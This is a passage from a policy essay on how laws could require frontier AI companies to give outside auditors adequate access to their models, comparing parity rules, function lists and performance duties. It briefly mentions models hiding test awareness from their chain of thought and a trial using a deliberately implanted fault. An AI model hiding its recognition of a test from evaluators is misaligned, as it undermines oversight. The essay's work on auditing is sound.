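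The statute could refer to a technical annex that lists the functions and that a regulator could update. The list shouldn't be in the statute itself, because legislators would have to amend the law whenever researchers needed a new function.

A parity rule that gives outsiders only the access that the company's evaluators have would let the company leave work on activations to a separate research team and give outsiders only prompt access. The EU regulation avoids this by referring to employees in general. It also says that access isn't limited to what employees have, so the Commission could ask for a function that nobody at the company uses.

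Enforcing parity requires knowing what employees can do. Regulators could request documents showing this under Article 91, and evaluators working inside the company could check whether the answer was complete. Outsiders without such access couldn't enforce parity.

Performance duties fit the purpose of an audit best, because a company has to provide whatever the test needs, including functions nobody thought of when the law passed. The company also doesn't have to give access to model internals for questions that auditors can answer with queries.

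Their weakness is that companies and evaluators can disagree about whether the access was enough. A company might say that evaluators can study test awareness by reading the chain of thought, while the evaluators reply that the model often doesn't write down what it recognises. The regulator could settle this with a trial. The company would train a specific fault into a copy of the model. Two equally skilled teams who hadn't been told the fault would then look for it, one with the company's proposed access and the other with deeper access. If only the team with deeper access could find it reliably, the proposed access would be inadequate. The regulator would have to change the fault each time so that companies couldn't prepare for it.

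The best law would probably make the performance duty the main rule, use a short list as the minimum, and rely on parity to cover useful tools that the list didn't yet include. A company could still exploit a weakness in one rule, but it would be harder to satisfy all three without giving auditors useful access.

### Who could maintain the standard

Companies know how their models work and would have to build the interface, so nobody can write a practical standard without them. But they also have an interest in keeping the standard narrow. Evaluators know which functions they need, but they have an incentive to ask for too much because they do little of the work of providing extra access. A working group should include both, and a public body should decide when they disagree.

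The formal standards bodies have the authority to write a standard but no obvious text to start from. The AI Act lets companies rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised European standard replaces it, and CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, would be the natural bodies to write it. ISO's existing standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation runs its AI work, not how an outsider reads a model's activations. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as O'Brien suggests.

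Brundage and colleagues propose another option, based on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would write standards for the government to approve, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body could work faster than a government department while leaving the government with authority over the standards. It would also need power over the companies being audited, because punishing an auditor for a poor audit doesn't make a company give access to its model.

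Whoever maintains the standard will need a fixed schedule for reviewing it. The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to review its rules for companies' safety frameworks at least once a year, and an annual review would suit the standard's list of functions too. The reviewers could look at the requests companies had refused and add functions that several auditors had needed.

The work could start before any new law passes. The AI Evaluator Forum could add a short technical annex to AEF-1 that covers the few points nearly all language models share, and test it with a company that already admits outside evaluators. The Commission could then cite the annex in its access decisions instead of writing the technical details for every model.
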